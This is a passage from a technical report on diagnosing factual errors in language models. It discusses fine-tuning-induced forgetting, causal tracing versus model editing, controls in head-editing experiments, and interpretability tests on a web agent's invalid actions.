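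When they did this for birth years, accuracy on the test people's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. The model had already learned these facts, and the new questions were about different people, so unfamiliar subjects didn't cause the errors. Accuracy on universities, majors and death years also fell by more than half when the new facts were about the same attribute.

The researchers measured how much attention the model paid to the person's name as it produced the first token of the answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28. As the share of new facts in the training data rose, the name received less attention and the model became less accurate. This resembles the Curie case, where the heads read too little from the name. But the correlation can't show that the drop in attention caused the drop in accuracy, so they also tried to restore the attention.

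First, Dang and colleagues added a training penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their values before fine-tuning. This reduced the errors on the affected attribute. It also improved accuracy on a separate set of questions about real entities, but the model's attention to the names in those questions was even lower than without the penalty. Accuracy can therefore recover without more attention to the name, which weakens the proposed explanation. They note that training on known facts normally increases attention to names and that the penalty limits this increase, which may explain the lower attention but not the improved accuracy.

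A method called KnownPatch puts known facts at the end of training data that otherwise consists entirely of new facts. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model fine-tuned only on known facts, and attention to names partly recovered. Mixing the same facts in throughout training worked less well. KnownPatch is a useful repair, but further training can change any of the weights, so it doesn't isolate attention as the cause.

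Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, gave a different explanation, based on a much smaller model trained from scratch on biographies. When they introduced new people, the model quickly forgot many of the old ones, but its attention patterns hardly changed. They then reproduced the forgetting in a small network with no attention layers, and concluded that the new facts had mainly corrupted the associations stored in the feed-forward (MLP) layers.

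In this report's terms, Dang and colleagues found something like failed selection, while Zucchet and colleagues found damaged storage. The models and training formats differed, so both could be right about their own model. Neither study patched activations between a healthy model and a damaged one on the same failed question. Dang and colleagues' models would suit this test well because they start from the same weights and differ only in their fine-tuning data. If copying the healthy model's attention weights into the damaged one restored the right birth year, that would support failed selection. If only copying the MLP outputs at the name restored it, that would support damaged storage.

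They also found that after the model learned new facts through one kind of reasoning question, accuracy fell by 17% to 19% on other questions with similar wording, but by only 6% to 7% on questions with different wording. It made little difference whether the questions had the same meaning. A rewording that shares few words with the failed prompt may therefore be more likely to avoid the fault and give a correct run to use as the reference.

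### Confirmation by repair

If a diagnosis is right, repairing the faulty component should correct the error, so this is a reasonable test. But a successful repair is weaker evidence than it appears, because changes elsewhere in the model may also correct the error.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced the effect of restoring the MLP outputs around each layer. They then used ROME, an editing method from the same paper as causal tracing, to replace each fact with a false one by changing the weights of a single MLP layer. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability:

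$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

Facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to change there, which suggests that tracing does not show where to edit. At layer 6, the usual layer for these edits, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

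Part of the reason could be that rewrite scores varied little. They averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most when they designed the goal to resemble causal tracing, so that the edit had to make the model produce the right answer despite noise on the subject.

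In their interpretation, tracing measures where the model's activations carry a fact during a run, which may not be where a change to the weights works best. Since layers add their outputs to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer may override information from several others. On this view, the poor correlation doesn't make the tracing results wrong, but a successful edit doesn't confirm them either.

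*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives a more direct warning. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions. An earlier method had used classifiers to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then added a fixed vector to each head's output to make the answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch found that this worked much better on the chosen heads than on random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standard, this is strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

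They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, instead of using a fixed vector. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads, but so did editing many of the random sets. Five of 24 randomly chosen single heads gave equally good results, and the classifiers had rated none of these five highly. A random-head control can be misleading if the edit suits the chosen heads better than the random ones, so the experimenter should optimize the edit separately for each set.

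A repair is better evidence for a diagnosis if it carries no information about the answer. Copying attention weights comes much closer to this than training an edit on the right answers. Trying each repair on errors with different diagnoses also helps. In the invented cases, restoring attention should correct the Curie error but not the Johnston one, while training on a few articles about Johnston should correct hers without affecting Curie's. If both repairs corrected both errors, there would be little evidence that the errors had different causes. Yu and colleagues' repair can't provide this comparison because they trained the MLP and attention steps together.

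### When there is no clean subject swap

Short factual prompts make these experiments relatively easy. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum changes the right answer from Paris to Rome and changes little else. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried similar methods on a web agent, a model that completes tasks by clicking and typing on websites. The agent, which used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received a description of the page and a list of available actions at each step. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, it often tried to use a search box that didn't exist.

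The researchers looked for attention heads and MLP layers that affected whether the agent chose a valid action. They then tripled the output of the ten most important heads and halved the output of three MLP layers. This corrected 4.4% of the invalid actions but made 3.5% of the valid ones invalid. Because valid actions were about twice as common, applying the same rates to all 2,071 actions would give about 30 corrections and 49 new errors. The best of the many other combinations they tried corrected 8.9% of the invalid actions and made 2.4% of the valid ones invalid.

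Single components didn't explain the errors either. Amplifying one MLP layer tenfold could make a valid action invalid, but it often produced a meaningless string of characters, whereas the agent's own errors were usually actions that would have been sensible on a different page. An intervention can therefore cause an error without reproducing the one under investigation.

Aghzal and colleagues give several reasons they couldn't set up a comparison as clean as the Eiffel Tower swap. The important information was in a long list of actions, and knowing that the list mattered wasn't enough to identify which of its properties led to a particular choice. The prompt also repeated some of this information. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the selected element, so it could recover that element from the history when the researchers corrupted the list.

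Valid and invalid actions also came from different tasks, pages and histories. The researchers tried to make matched pairs by removing the action the agent had correctly chosen, but this led to an invalid action only 38% of the time. By the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs. The two runs were often on different pages by then, so their activations no longer corresponded.

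One intervention did work well. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from the activations whether an action would be invalid, then shifted the activations in the direction the classifier associated with valid actions. This corrected 85% of invalid actions and broke 7% of valid ones. But when they changed the list of actions from JSON, a structured data format, to a numbered list, the same intervention corrected only 58%, so the direction depended partly on the format of the prompt. Correcting the actions also didn't explain why the agent had invented one.

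These errors concern information in the prompt rather than stored facts, so the results don't show that the tests fail on a question about Obama's birthplace. But they suggest caution when a factual error appears late in a long conversation. The experimenter can first ask the same question on its own. If the model still answers "Chicago", it is much better to run the tests on this short prompt. If it answers "Honolulu", something in the conversation contributed to the error, and the experimenter can then remove earlier messages one at a time until the answer changes.
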